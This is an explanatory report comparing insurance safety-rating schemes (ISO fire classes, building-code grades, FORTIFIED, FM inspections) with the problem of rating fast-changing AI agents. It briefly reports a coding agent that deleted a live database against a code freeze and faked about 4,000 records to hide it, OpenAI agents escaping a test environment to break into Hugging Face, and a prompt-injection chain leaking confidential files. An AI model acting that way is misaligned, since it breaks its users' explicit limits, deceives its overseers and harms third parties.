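# Safety ratings for AI systems that change quickly and have no loss history

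## What a safety rating is and why AI is hard to rate

A safety rating is a published grade or score that ranks systems by how much harm to expect from them in a stated use. Car buyers know the crash-test ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American auto insurers fund. Property insurers use similar grades for towns' fire protection.

Insurers, buyers and regulators use such ratings for different decisions. An insurer decides whether to offer cover, at what price, up to what amount and with which exceptions. A buyer chooses between products and decides how much to let the chosen one do unsupervised. A regulator can make a minimum grade a condition of sale or of a public contract. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that business customers routinely refuse suppliers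 who cannot prove they have insurance. An insurer's decision about a product can therefore also determine whether customers get to use it.

The property ratings are backed by decades of recorded losses, and anyone can check the grades against them. An AI rating has almost no such record, and the rated system may be changed or replaced within weeks.

### Two warehouses

An example with invented figures explains most of the insurance terms. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 similar warehouses for a year, half of them with sprinklers. A loss is a harm that costs money, here a fire. Exposure is the amount of use over which losses can occur, here 1,000 warehouse-years. Frequency is the number of losses per unit of exposure, and severity is the cost of each loss. Sprinklers do a lot to stop a fire from spreading but don't stop one from starting, so assume the frequency is the same in both halves,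 at one fire per hundred warehouses a year.

| | Without sprinklers | With sprinklers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency (fires per warehouse-year) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Severity (average cost of a fire) | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected loss per warehouse-year | $20,000 | $4,000 |

The last row is frequency times severity. The insurer has to charge more than that to pay its staff and make a profit. It also tracks its loss ratio, which is losses divided by premiums over the same period.

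Now suppose the insurer cannot tell the two kinds of building apart and charges every owner $18,000. Expected losses average $12,000, so the loss ratio looks healthy at 67%. But owners with sprinklers are paying $18,000 to cover $4,000 of expected losses, and a competitor will offer them a lower price. Once they leave, the insurer has only the buildings without sprinklers, at a loss ratio of 111%, a problem insurers call adverse selection. An insurer that can tell the buildings apart charges $30,000 without sprinklers and $6,000 with them, which keeps the loss ratio at 67% for both and gives owners a reason to install sprinklers.

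One way to tell safer insured parties from riskier ones is experience rating, which sets each party's price from its own past losses. This works for a firm with thousands of delivery vans and dozens of crashes a year, but it is close to useless for a single warehouse. If warehouses average one fire per hundred years, about 90% of them will go a decade without one, whether or not they have sprinklers.

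The alternative is a rating schedule, a fixed list of inspected features, each worth a set number of points that add up to a grade. Sprinklers might earn 40 points, good water pressure 20, and clear aisles 10. The schedule can grade a building that has never burned, but it takes fires in other buildings to learn how many points sprinklers deserve. With about ten fires a year across 1,000 warehouses, the insurer can eventually check whether the high scorers lost less.

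### What gets rated when the product is an AI system

Several questions here start from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026). Its authors work at insurers such as QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, universities, policy institutes, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance and stands to gain if the argument persuades people. The other authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the report.

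The report is about AI agents, which are systems that take an instruction in ordinary language, form a plan and act on it with little or no human oversight. Most agents run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that serves as the base for many different products. Each product should not simply inherit the foundation model's rating, because the model is only one component and products built on the same model can differ in safety.

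The rated system is the whole product as deployed, including the model and its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, because all of these together cause or avoid harm. Trout and colleagues compare an agent that summarises internal documents for a law firm with one that executes trades at a brokerage. The two could have the same model and guardrails, but a mistake by the trading agent can move a client's money, while a mistake by the summarising agent wastes a lawyer's time. Products can also differ in their safeguards. One voice agent that gives customers financial advice may have a filter on its answers and a person to take over hard cases, while another has neither.

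Permissions matter at least as much. The report's "rule of two", a rule of thumb, allows an agent at most two of three powers (reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and sending messages out or making important changes). An email assistant with all three can open a message that contains a hidden instruction, look up a confidential file and send it to a stranger. Removing any one of these powers breaks the attack chain, even if the model stays the same.

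In a similar example from the report, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. It then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. With read-only access, the agent could still have given terrible advice about the database, but it could not have deleted it.

A version is one fixed configuration of the rated system, so changing any part makes a new version. Rewriting the instructions makes a new version even if the model stays the same, and so does an update from the model's provider, even if the operator changes nothing.

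### Few recorded losses

To repeat the warehouse exercise for AI agents, an insurer would need a count of losses, the cost of each and the amount of use that produced them, but the data on all three are poor.

Data on costs is the scarcest. According to Trout and colleagues, public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever include exact dollar figures. Insurers can borrow some severity estimates from elsewhere, since a data leak costs roughly the same whether a chatbot or an employee caused it, but those estimates don't help them predict how often AI incidents will happen.

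Lawsuits are the most visible sign of harm, but their number varies widely with the definition. The same report cites about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, while its filtered copy of a George Washington University litigation database holds 173 generative AI cases for all of 2023 to 2025. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a small base. Patent and copyright claims made up almost a quarter of those cases, and a dispute over training data reveals very little about how often a deployed agent will pay the wrong supplier.

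Some losses have surely happened without anyone counting them as AI losses. When a professional liability policy pays for bad advice that an AI agent drafted, the insurer records the claim as bad advice.

Exposure is also hard to measure. Revenue and headcount, the usual proxies, hardly distinguish a firm that runs one summarising tool from a firm with fleets of customer-service agents, so Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure use directly, for example by counting calls to the model. They also report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tried to relate incidents to use from public data. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of use grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% in two years. This fall would be encouraging if real, but the incident index mixes lawsuits with banned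 accounts and reports of illegal content, and the method does not give an absolute rate. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

A record without losses is also weaker evidence for AI products because they share parts. Three providers account for over 80% of the market in foundation models for businesses, and a defect at one of them could hit thousands of insured firms at once. Warehouse fires are mostly independent of one another, so ten a year make a usable sample. But if all 1,000 warehouses had the same faulty valve, years without a fire would give the insurer almost no information about the day the valve fails.

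### Systems that change before losses can accumulate

More data would ease the problem of having few recorded losses, but it would not by itself ease the problem of AI systems changing quickly. An operator could have a thousand carefully documented failures, all from versions that nobody runs any more.

An insurance policy normally runs for twelve months, but Anthropic's models and their availability changed several times in four months of 2026. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. In June it published safety documentation for two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CSIS notes that the US government restricted both through export controls, and by July Trout and colleagues were writing about the "subsequent removal" of Mythos-class models.

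The length of task that agents can complete without help has been doubling roughly every four months, according to the same report, which means it grows about eightfold over a policy year. Task length is not a measure of risk, and a more capable agent may well make fewer mistakes on any given job. But operators give more capable agents longer and more consequential jobs, so the losses on record come from a different kind of work. The report estimates that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from service takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with about 10 years for cars and 45 for aircraft. It concludes that insurers' usual approach of selling a little cover, collecting loss data and expanding as the statistics improve will not work for AI agents.

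That conclusion is probably too strong for small, frequent failures, because software builds up exposure much faster than buildings do. An agent that handles a million requests a month and fails badly once in 100,000 will produce about ten failures in its first month, and the operator can learn from them before the next update. If it fails once in 50 million requests, the first failure will take about four years on average, which is longer than any version lasts. Those rare failures may be the expensive ones.

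### The insurance market in late 2026

Most insurance for AI losses comes from policies that do not mention AI, such as general liability or cyber policies written some years ago. These policies may well pay because they do not exclude AI, though the insurer never charged for the risk. The industry calls this silent cover. Aon estimates that it makes up more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

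Insurers have begun to close the gap from their side. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that much of the American market uses. Since January 2026 it has offered insurers optional clauses that take generative AI out of general liability policies. The three main versions are:

- CG 40 47, the broadest, which removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
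- CG 40 48, which removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08, which removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products already sold and jobs already finished.

The clauses apply broadly, to any harm "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job and could lose cover for a later claim on it. The standard definition includes any model that learns from data and can create content or responses, whether it drafts text or acts as an agent, and however carefully it is deployed. As with the flat $18,000 premium, the insurer treats all these uses alike, but here it doesn't offer anyone a price for cover.

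It is unclear how many policies now carry such a clause. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 exclusion records in state filings up to July 31, 2026, with 2,369 of them in force. An insurer that files one form in forty states can appear forty times in that count. CSIS refers to more than 60 insurers filing for AI exclusions in 2026. A filing only gives the insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG, for instance, says it adopts the standard forms automatically. Verisk's head of liability did not know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions when Insurance Journal asked him in July.

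Other lines of insurance are adopting AI exclusions at different rates. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, and Verisk is considering optional clauses for AI agents. The law firm Stewarts reports in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that AI exclusions were still not widespread in cyber insurance in December. It gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim of such an attack can probably claim on an ordinary cyber policy, but the operator of the agents cannot count on its own policy to pay for the damage they did to others.

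Brokers, who act for the buyers, dislike AI exclusions. In October Marsh, the largest broker, told leading insurers that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if the insurers imposed them. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Insurance policies written for AI exist, but their limits are low. CSIS puts the maximum at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and the reinsurer Munich Re confirmed to the Wall Street Journal a limit of up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. For comparison, Anthropic agreed to a single $1.5 billion settlement, which it is paying from its own funds.

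Smaller firms are getting a little more choice of insurance. In November the insurer Cowbell announced a standalone policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The policy goes on sale on January 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it is meant to cover agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval, expose data or produce unsafe output.

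Because there have been so few claims, specialist insurers often price these policies from simulated tests of how frequently the system goes wrong. Some also limit the cover to a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. If the supplier replaces that model partway through the policy, the customer could keep paying to insure a system it no longer uses.

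## How cities, buildings and industrial sites are rated

American fire insurers have graded towns for more than a century. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also writes the AI exclusions, now grades them using its *Fire Suppression Rating Schedule* (2012). Each community gets a class from 1 (best) to 10 for its ability to put out fires in buildings. According to Verisk's *Frequently Asked Questions*, virtually all US insurers of homes and business property use the class to calculate premiums.

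### Origins in city fires

In 1904 a fire in Baltimore destroyed 1,526 buildings on more than 70 blocks. Fire companies that came to help could not get water because their hoses did not fit the hydrants, as FireRescue1's *Remembering the legacy of the National Board of Fire Underwriters* recounts. The National Board, an association of insurers, then began sending engineers to inspect cities. Insurers began using the resulting grades in 1909, according to ISO's *Origins of Public Protection Grading*.

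The Online Books Page lists a schedule that the National Board published in 1915 for measuring insurance costs from insurers' combined losses. On December 14, 1916, the Board adopted the *Standard schedule for grading cities and towns of the United States*, the ancestor of ISO's present schedule. The 1916 schedule did not count fire losses. According to the Tax Foundation's *A Civic Guide to Economy in Municipal Government*, written some time after 1942, insurers calculated a base rate from a whole state's fire losses, then adjusted it for each city according to the city's grade. Only Texas gave a city direct credit for having fewer losses.

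Inspectors under the old schedule counted deficiencies, up to a maximum of 5,000 points, and every 500 points cost the city a class. No city had reached Class 1 when the guide appeared. ISO, founded in 1971, eventually inherited the work and now adds up credits instead. The weights have changed less than the arithmetic:

| | National Board, 1940s (share of deficiency points) | ISO, 2012 (points available) |
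|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 34% | 40 |
| Fire department | 30% | 50 |
| Fire alarms and emergency communications | 11% | 10 |
| Fire prevention | 6% | 5.5 |
| Structural conditions | 14% | none |
| Building laws | 4% | none |
| Police | 1% | none |

ISO considers the construction of individual buildings separately and has another schedule for building codes. The 5.5 points for prevention, which ISO calls "community risk reduction", cover fire codes, safety education and the investigation of fires. These points are added to the other 100, for a total of 105.5. The state fire marshal's office in North Carolina, which applies the schedule there, says in *How Does the Fire Department Rating Benefit for the Community?* that this arrangement rewards towns with prevention programmes without unduly affecting towns that have none.

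Prevention still counts for little in the schedule. The Property Insurance Association of Louisiana (PIAL)'s *FSRS Relative Point Value Guide* (2018) lists 0.55 of a point for an up-to-date fire code and up to 15 points for the staffing of fire crews. The class therefore mostly reflects severity (how far a fire gets before somebody puts it out) and only slightly reflects frequency (how often fires start).

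ISO's fire protection rating covers only the first response to a building fire and the property that response can save. It ignores simultaneous incidents, fires big enough to need further alarms, and the saving of lives, so a town with the top rating, Class 1, could still have a terrible ambulance service.

### How a town earns its points

A town has to meet minimum conditions before its points matter. For Class 8 or better, it needs a fire engine that can pump 750 gallons a minute, at least four firefighters responding to every reported building fire, and a water supply of 250 gallons a minute for two hours. A town without enough water can still get Class 9, or an intermediate class called 8B if its fire department is very good. A town that doesn't meet ISO's requirements for any other class gets Class 10.

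For Class 9, ISO uses an equipment list instead of the full schedule. The list totals 114 points, including 16 for a two-way radio, 14 for an extension ladder and 2 for a pike pole, and a department needs 100. A department with everything except the radio gets 98 points and is rated Class 10.

Napoleon Township in Michigan had enough water for the full schedule. These are its scores in ISO's *Public Protection Classification (PPC™) Summary Report* (2015):

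| Feature | Available | Napoleon |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for reporting emergencies | 3 | 2.40 |
| Call-takers and dispatchers | 4 | 2.60 |
| Circuits for alerting firefighters | 3 | 1.50 |
| Emergency communications, total | 10 | 6.50 |
| Engines, pumps and ladder trucks, with reserves | 14 | 11.04 |
| Deployment (distance from stations) | 10 | 7.17 |
| Personnel | 15 | 2.52 |
| Training | 9 | 1.28 |
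| Operating procedures | 2 | 2.00 |
| Fire department, total | 50 | 24.01 |
| Water available at test locations | 30 | 13.70 |
| Hydrant size, type and installation | 3 | 3.00 |
| Hydrant inspection and flow testing | 7 | 0.13 |
| Water supply, total | 40 | 16.83 |
| Community risk reduction | 5.5 | 0.53 |
| Deduction for uneven scores | | −1.19 |
| Total | 105.5 | 46.68 |

Most of these numbers come from smaller checklists. For example, ISO scored the dispatchers 65 out of 100, then scaled that to 2.60 out of 4 points. They got full marks for how quickly they received and processed alarms, but 0 out of 20 for dispatch protocols, the prepared questions that help a call-taker classify an emergency.

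ISO's *Items Considered in the FSRS* describes how ISO compares what a town's fire department has with what it needs. The deployment score depends on how much of the community lies within 1.5 miles of an engine and 2.5 miles of a ladder or service truck. A department can instead use its dispatch records to show that crews arrive in time. Firefighters who respond from home earn less credit than those waiting at the station, because it takes time to notify them and get them to the fire. Napoleon had most of the trucks it needed but lost 12.48 points on personnel and 7.72 on training.

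The water score begins with an estimate of how much water particular buildings would need. ISO calculates a construction factor, in gallons per minute, as

C = 18 × F × √A

where A is the effective floor area in square feet and F is 1.5 for a wooden building, 0.8 for a non-combustible one and 0.6 for a fire-resistive one. It then multiplies by a factor for the contents and adds up to 60% for nearby or connected buildings.

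For a non-combustible warehouse of 40,000 square feet, C is 2,880, which ISO rounds to 3,000. Multiplying by the warehouse contents factor of 1.15 gives 3,450, which rounds to 3,500 gallons a minute if there are no buildings close by. The same warehouse built of wood would need 6,500.

At each test location, ISO compares the water needed with the capacity of the waterworks, the mains and the hydrants within 1,000 feet, and credits the lowest of these figures. A large reservoir behind a narrow pipe gets credit only for what the pipe can carry. Napoleon's score of 13.70 out of 30 means it could deliver about 46% of the water its test locations needed.

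### The deduction for uneven scores

Fire engines are not much use without water, and water is not much use without a crew to pump it. If ISO only added up the points, a town could make up for a bad water supply by buying more engines. ISO therefore subtracts points when the two scores are out of proportion, and calls the deduction "divergence". If F now stands for the fire department score and W for the water score, the formula is

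deduction = 0.5 × |W − 0.8 × F|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap matters. The formula uses 0.8 because the maximum water score, 40, is 80% of the maximum fire department score, 50. As PIAL notes, the deduction is zero when the water score is exactly 80% of the fire department score.

In Napoleon, 80% of the fire department score is 19.21. The water score of 16.83 is 2.38 below that, and the deduction is half the gap, or 1.19.

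The deduction can be much larger. Suppose two towns each have 72 points for fire department and water combined, plus 8 for communications. The first has 40 for its fire department and 32 for water, so it keeps all 80 points. The second has the full 50 for its fire department but only 22 for water, so it loses 9 points and drops to 71, one class lower.

The deduction also affects which improvements raise the total most. When water is the weaker side, as in Napoleon, an extra point for water raises the total by 1.5 because it also shrinks the gap, while an extra point for the fire department raises it by only 0.6. The deduction offsets only part of the gain from improving the stronger side, so the second town can still raise its total that way. ISO is stricter with individual properties that need more than 3,500 gallons a minute, such as the wooden warehouse. It grades these separately and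 uses the lower of the fire department and water credits, so extra engines cannot make up for missing water.

### From points to a class

ISO turns points into classes in steps of ten. A score of 90 or more is Class 1, 80 to 89.99 is Class 2, and so on down to Class 10 for anything below 10. Napoleon's 46.68 points put it in Class 6.

The township was 3.32 points short of Class 5, and testing its hydrants was probably the easiest way to gain them. A full programme of flow tests every five years is worth 2.4 points in North Carolina's breakdown, and Napoleon had at most 0.13 of those. The other 2.27 would count one and a half times because water was the weaker side of its rating, bringing the total to just over 50. Unless the tests showed that the mains were weaker than ISO had assumed, Napoleon could have moved up a class. Testing would help the township find broken hydrants before a fire,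 but it would not add firefighters or water.

A building's class within the township depends on its distance from a fire station and from water. ISO's full result for Napoleon was "6/6Y". Class 6 applies to properties within five road miles of a fire station and 1,000 feet of a hydrant or other accepted water source. Class 6Y applies to those within five road miles of a station but farther from water. Properties more than five road miles from a station are in Class 10, although ISO makes a small allowance, called 10W, for those within seven miles that have water nearby.

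The insurer, not ISO, then sets the premium, using the class and what it knows about the building, including its construction, its use and any sprinklers.

### Records, and how they age

Inspectors cannot observe a year of training or hydrant maintenance, so much of the grade depends on records. Under the ISO schedule, a department needs complete records for full credit, gets at most 75% for partial records in most cases, and gets nothing without records. The U.S. Fire Administration (2015) summarizes this for fire chiefs as "No Records, No Credit". A well-trained department that keeps poor records can therefore score lower than a mediocre one that keeps good records.

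A town's fire rating gives less credit for older evidence. A town that inspects its hydrants every year earns 30 points for doing so, compared with 20 for every two years, 10 for every three and none for every five. Flow tests earn full credit if done every five years and none if done every ten. Fire codes also lose points with age. An edition published within five years of the grading earns 10 points on the prevention checklist, a six-year-old edition earns 8.6, and a ten-year-old one earns 2.76.

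ISO has no single expiry date for the whole grade. According to its report for Napoleon, ISO surveys a community whenever a change of class looks possible. Verisk's *PPC Evaluating Fire Protection at the Grass Roots* adds that ISO also repeats surveys periodically, whether or not it has heard of any changes. Between surveys, software scans news and other media for local developments that might warrant a new survey. A survey combines written information, interviews with the officials in charge and visits to the facilities.

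### Grading building codes and their enforcement

Hurricane Andrew caused more than $15.5 billion in insured losses in 1992, partly because Florida communities had not strictly enforced their building codes. ISO responded with a second schedule, the Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule. According to its *What is the Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule (BCEGS®)?*, ISO gathered information from more than 1,500 building code officials and tested the schedule in 154 communities in Florida, Georgia and the Carolinas.

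ISO's *Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule (BCEGS®)* puts the number of data points at 1,243 per community. They cover three areas:

- Code administration includes which codes the community has adopted, whether local amendments weaken them, and how well the staff are trained and certified.
- Plan review is the check of drawings before construction starts. ISO looks at whether the department has enough qualified people for its workload and how thoroughly they check.
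- Field inspection is the same kind of check on the building site, including whether inspectors follow up on the violations they find.

Administration carries somewhat more than half of the 100 points, and the other two areas split the rest about equally. A town earns credit for adopting a code, and older editions earn less, much as in the fire schedule. But most of the points depend on the department's staff and routines, so a town can't get a good class by adopting the latest code without enforcing it.

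The building department supplies much of the data through a questionnaire and a separate data sheet for each employee who enforces the code. ISO's field representatives go through the answers with local officials and normally repeat the survey about every five years. ISO then calculates two scores from 0 to 100, one for single-family and two-family houses and one for commercial and industrial buildings, and converts each to a class from 1 to 10.

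ISO then files suggested discounts with the state insurance regulator. Once the regulator approves or acknowledges them, insurers that have authorised ISO to file on their behalf can apply them automatically. A class generally applies only to buildings completed in or after the year of the grading, since better inspection now doesn't change how older buildings were constructed.

ISO cites different evidence for the two schedules. For fire protection, it says insurance statistics confirm the link between good classes and low fire losses. For building codes, it points to studies of disasters and to experts' estimates that strict enforcement in Florida would have cut Hurricane Andrew's losses by 30% to 40%. Insurers adopted the building-code schedule based on such studies and engineering arguments, before there was loss data from graded communities.

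### FORTIFIED designations for single buildings

The FORTIFIED programme checks whether a contractor nailed down a particular roof properly, which a town's building code class doesn't show. The Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety (IBHS), a research organisation that property insurers fund, runs the programme. IBHS grew out of the institute that helped ISO develop the building code schedule.

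FORTIFIED has no points. A house either meets all the requirements of a level or it doesn't get that level, and each level includes the one before:

- Roof requires stronger nailing of the roof deck, a seal over the joints between its boards, and reinforced edges. The seal is there to keep water out if wind strips off the shingles.
- Silver adds protection for openings such as windows and garage doors, and stronger attachment of porches and similar structures.
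- Gold adds a continuous chain of connections that ties the roof to the walls and the walls to the foundation.

FORTIFIED doesn't let owners trade one feature against another, which suits wind damage better than a points total would. If a garage door fails, wind enters and pushes up on the roof from inside, and a good score for the windows doesn't prevent that. ISO's divergence formula partly corrects for weak links.

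The owner hires an independent evaluator whom IBHS has certified. The evaluator documents the work with photographs and forms from the contractor and sends the file to IBHS, which reviews it and decides whether to issue the designation. Shingles hide the nails and the seal, so an evaluator who arrives after the roofers have finished may not be able to establish what is underneath. A good roof can therefore be denied the designation for lack of evidence.

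A designation lasts five years. To renew it, the owner needs another evaluation of the roof's condition and any alterations to the house. Some insurers offer discounts for designated homes, and Alabama requires insurers to do so.

### FM's inspections of industrial sites

The insurer FM, known until 2024 as FM Global, covers large commercial and industrial properties and sends its own engineers to inspect them. Its origins go back to 1835, when Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, could not get a lower premium after making his mill safer. He and other mill owners set up a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, and made good fire protection a condition of joining.

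An FM engineer walks through a plant with the staff and looks for anything that could cause a large loss or make one worse. The engineer checks that sprinkler valves are open, tests the water supply and pumps, and reads the maintenance records. How the plant uses the building matters as much as the equipment. Sprinklers that can control a fire in crates of metal parts may not control one in plastic goods on the same shelves, so a change of stock can leave a warehouse unprotected even if the sprinklers still work. The engineer also considers flood, wind and earthquake, and how long production would stop if one important machine burned.

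FM's engineers compare what they find with the company's loss prevention data sheets, which are free to read and specify, for instance, how much water sprinklers must deliver for a given material stacked to a given height. They give the customer a list of recommendations, usually with estimates of how large a loss could be before and after each fix. On later visits, engineers check what the customer has done about the recommendations.

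Industrial insurers have long used the term "highly protected risks" for the best-protected sites, where a large loss is unlikely because several protections work together. Typically the building resists fire, the sprinklers suit its contents, the water supply is strong and reliable, somebody monitors the alarms, and the managers keep all of it in working order. Insurers have no universal pass mark and judge sites somewhat differently.

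Inspection findings affect the terms of cover as well as the price. An insurer can offer a highly protected plant more cover or a lower deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. If the customer ignores a serious recommendation, the insurer can raise the deductible, limit what it pays for that hazard, or refuse to insure the site. FM pays the claims on the sites it inspects, so it loses money when its engineers rate a site too generously, whereas ISO and IBHS don't pay for fire or storm losses in the places they grade.

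### What the schemes have in common

All four schemes deal mainly with things that change slowly. A water main lasts for decades and a town doesn't replace its fire department between surveys, so a grade based on last year's visit is usually still about right. The exceptions are mostly things that people can change in an afternoon, such as whether a valve is open or what goods a warehouse holds. FM handles valve closures separately from its regular visits. A customer that shuts off sprinklers for repairs is supposed to tag the valve, notify FM and take extra precautions until the valve is open again. An AI product is more like the valve, since its operator can change its instructions or permissions just as quickly.

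They also rely on features that an inspector can see, measure or find in a record. ISO can measure how much water the hydrants in Napoleon deliver without waiting for a fire. Physics and experience with other fires connect the flow of water to the likely damage. Training and management are harder to judge, so the schemes fall back on hours, certificates and logs.

Owners can find out what inspectors want. FORTIFIED's standards and FM's data sheets are public, and fire chiefs can read ISO's schedule for free, although most other people must pay. A chief can work out that two points for hydrant tests are worth more than two for training. The old National Board was less helpful because it published the deficiencies it found but would not predict exactly how a planned improvement would affect the grade.

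Inspectors also return to catch equipment that has worn out and recommendations that the owner never carried out. FORTIFIED has the strictest rule, because a designation lapses after five years unless the owner produces new evidence. A town, by contrast, can keep its old fire class until ISO surveys it again.

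## Whether better-rated property suffers smaller losses

Researchers who compared ratings with insurance claims have mostly found smaller losses in better-rated property. They have good evidence that well-rated property does better than badly rated or unrated property, but much less evidence that each step up a rating scale reduces losses.

People who say that a rating works often run together three separate statements:

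- Good construction or fire protection reduces losses.
- The grade identifies the property that has it.
- The insurance discount matches the reduction in losses.

Whether a feature reduces losses, whether inspectors can detect it, and how large a discount it justifies are separate questions. A sealed roof may keep out rain even if inspectors can't tell which roofs are sealed. Inspectors who can tell still don't know whether owners should get 10% or 50% off their insurance premium.

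Supporters of stricter building codes often quote a saving of $11 for every $1 of cost. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), a report by the National Institute of Building Sciences, estimated this ratio with a model. The report compared expected future damage from floods, hurricane winds and earthquakes for buildings designed to 2018 codes and buildings designed to the standards of about 1990. It also counted avoided deaths, injuries and lost business. If the model is right, the ratio supports the first statement but not the other two, because the calculation doesn't include towns' grades or owners' discounts.

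### Stronger codes and storm losses

Florida's building code can be tested against actual losses. The state adopted a strict code after Hurricane Andrew, which took full effect in 2002, and seven hurricanes hit in 2004 and 2005. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used ten years of paid insurance losses to compare homes built before and after the change. ISO supplied the data, which covered about 12.5% of Florida's homes and included 593,663 claims worth over $8 billion, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*. The researchers used wind speeds and durations from 18 storms to separate the effect of the code from that of the weather.

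*Building for Disaster*, the researchers' summary in The Regulatory Review, reports that homes built to the new code suffered 53% less damage and were also less likely to produce a claim, which together reduced losses by 72%. If the two effects multiply, the newer homes had about 40% fewer claims. An earlier version of the study gave estimates from 47% to 72%, so the reported figure is at the top of that range.

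A study by IBHS, which runs FORTIFIED, had similar results. It found that in Hurricane Charley in 2004, homes built after 1996 had 60% fewer claims than older homes, and that their claims were 42% smaller. Together, those figures imply losses about 77% lower.

Comparing houses by year of construction mixes the effect of the building code with the effect of age. A house finished in 2003 had a nearly new roof when the 2004 storms came, and new roofs probably leak less under any code. Research on California wildfires suggests that codes also matter apart from age. A home built in 2008 or later was about 40% less likely to burn down than a 1990 home in an identical fire, and the researchers found strong evidence that code changes were the reason (BD+C's *California's wildfire building code significantly reduces structural loss*).

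New rules do not always reduce damage. *Coastal Building Codes and Hurricane Damage* (2013) found that some Florida homes built after coastal standards changed did worse in Hurricane Charley than older homes in similar locations. The Journalist's Resource describes those changes as a relaxation of the standards.

Savings per dollar are much less certain than the reduction in losses, even with real claims data. The earlier version of the Florida study estimated the benefit at $2.37 per dollar over 50 years, while the published version estimated it at $6. The ratio ranged from 2.67 to 7.93 across different samples of the data. The 50-year projection also assumed that future winds would resemble those of 2001 to 2010, a decade with an unusual cluster of hurricanes.

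### Whether building code grades add information

The 72% figure compares old homes with new ones, so it doesn't test ISO's building code grades. The same three researchers tested the grades in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation of a Statewide Building Code* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017) by comparing windstorm losses across Florida ZIP codes with different grades. They found that strong local adoption and enforcement reduced losses by a further 15% to 25%.

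Suppose an older home would lose $100 in a storm. A similar home built under the new code would lose $28, and strict local enforcement would cut that to between $21 and $24 if the further reduction applies to the remaining loss. An insurer therefore learns far more from the year of construction than from the town's grade, but the grade still helps. Two of the researchers had earlier found that better grades were associated with 10% to 20% lower hail losses in Missouri, a statistically significant difference.

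According to Verisk, which owns the grading scheme, the analysis controlled for wind, distance to the coast, housing density, mobile homes and income, among other things. But it compared grades 1 to 4 as one group with grades 5 to 10 and ungraded places as another. Most Florida grades fell between 2 and 6, and the 15% difference Verisk reports between the two groups doesn't show that a grade 2 town loses less than a grade 3 town.

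The towns also differed in ways unrelated to inspectors. In *Characteristics of Resilient Cities and the Positive Impacts of Building Codes* (2019), Simmons and Czajkowski found that the best grades went to urban, wealthier places facing the most wind. Greater exposure to wind would make good grades look less useful than they are. Wealth could make them look more useful than they are, if richer owners take better care of their roofs in ways the control for income doesn't capture.

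### FORTIFIED homes in Hurricane Sally

A better test compares individual houses on the same streets. Hurricane Sally made this possible in September 2020, when it hit an area of coastal Alabama with thousands of FORTIFIED homes. The state's insurance department and the University of Alabama's Center for Risk and Insurance Research analysed insurance claims from the storm and reported the results in *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025).

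The researchers collected data from 86 insurers and, after cleaning it, had 40,195 policies on single-family homes. The main comparison leaves out 7,685 houses built or re-roofed under local codes that copy FORTIFIED. That left 25,093 conventional houses, 1,705 with the Roof designation and 5,712 with Gold.

The researchers first compared simple averages. They then removed damage from falling trees, which caused 46% of claims and which FORTIFIED isn't designed to prevent. At that point Gold seemed to reduce claims less than Roof did, by 63% against 69%, but Gold houses were closer to the sea and faced stronger winds. So the researchers finally matched each FORTIFIED house with the nearest conventional house, no more than a quarter of a mile away:

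| | Roof | Neighbours of Roof | Gold | Neighbours of Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 1,558 | 1,558 | 5,150 | 5,150 |
| Share with a claim | 4.8% | 17.8% | 5.6% | 23.8% |
| Average claim, as a share of home value | 6.3% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Average loss per house | $791 | $3,341 | $938 | $4,897 |
| Average premium | $1,830 | $2,163 | $1,303 | $2,265 |
| Loss ratio | 43% | 154% | 72% | 216% |

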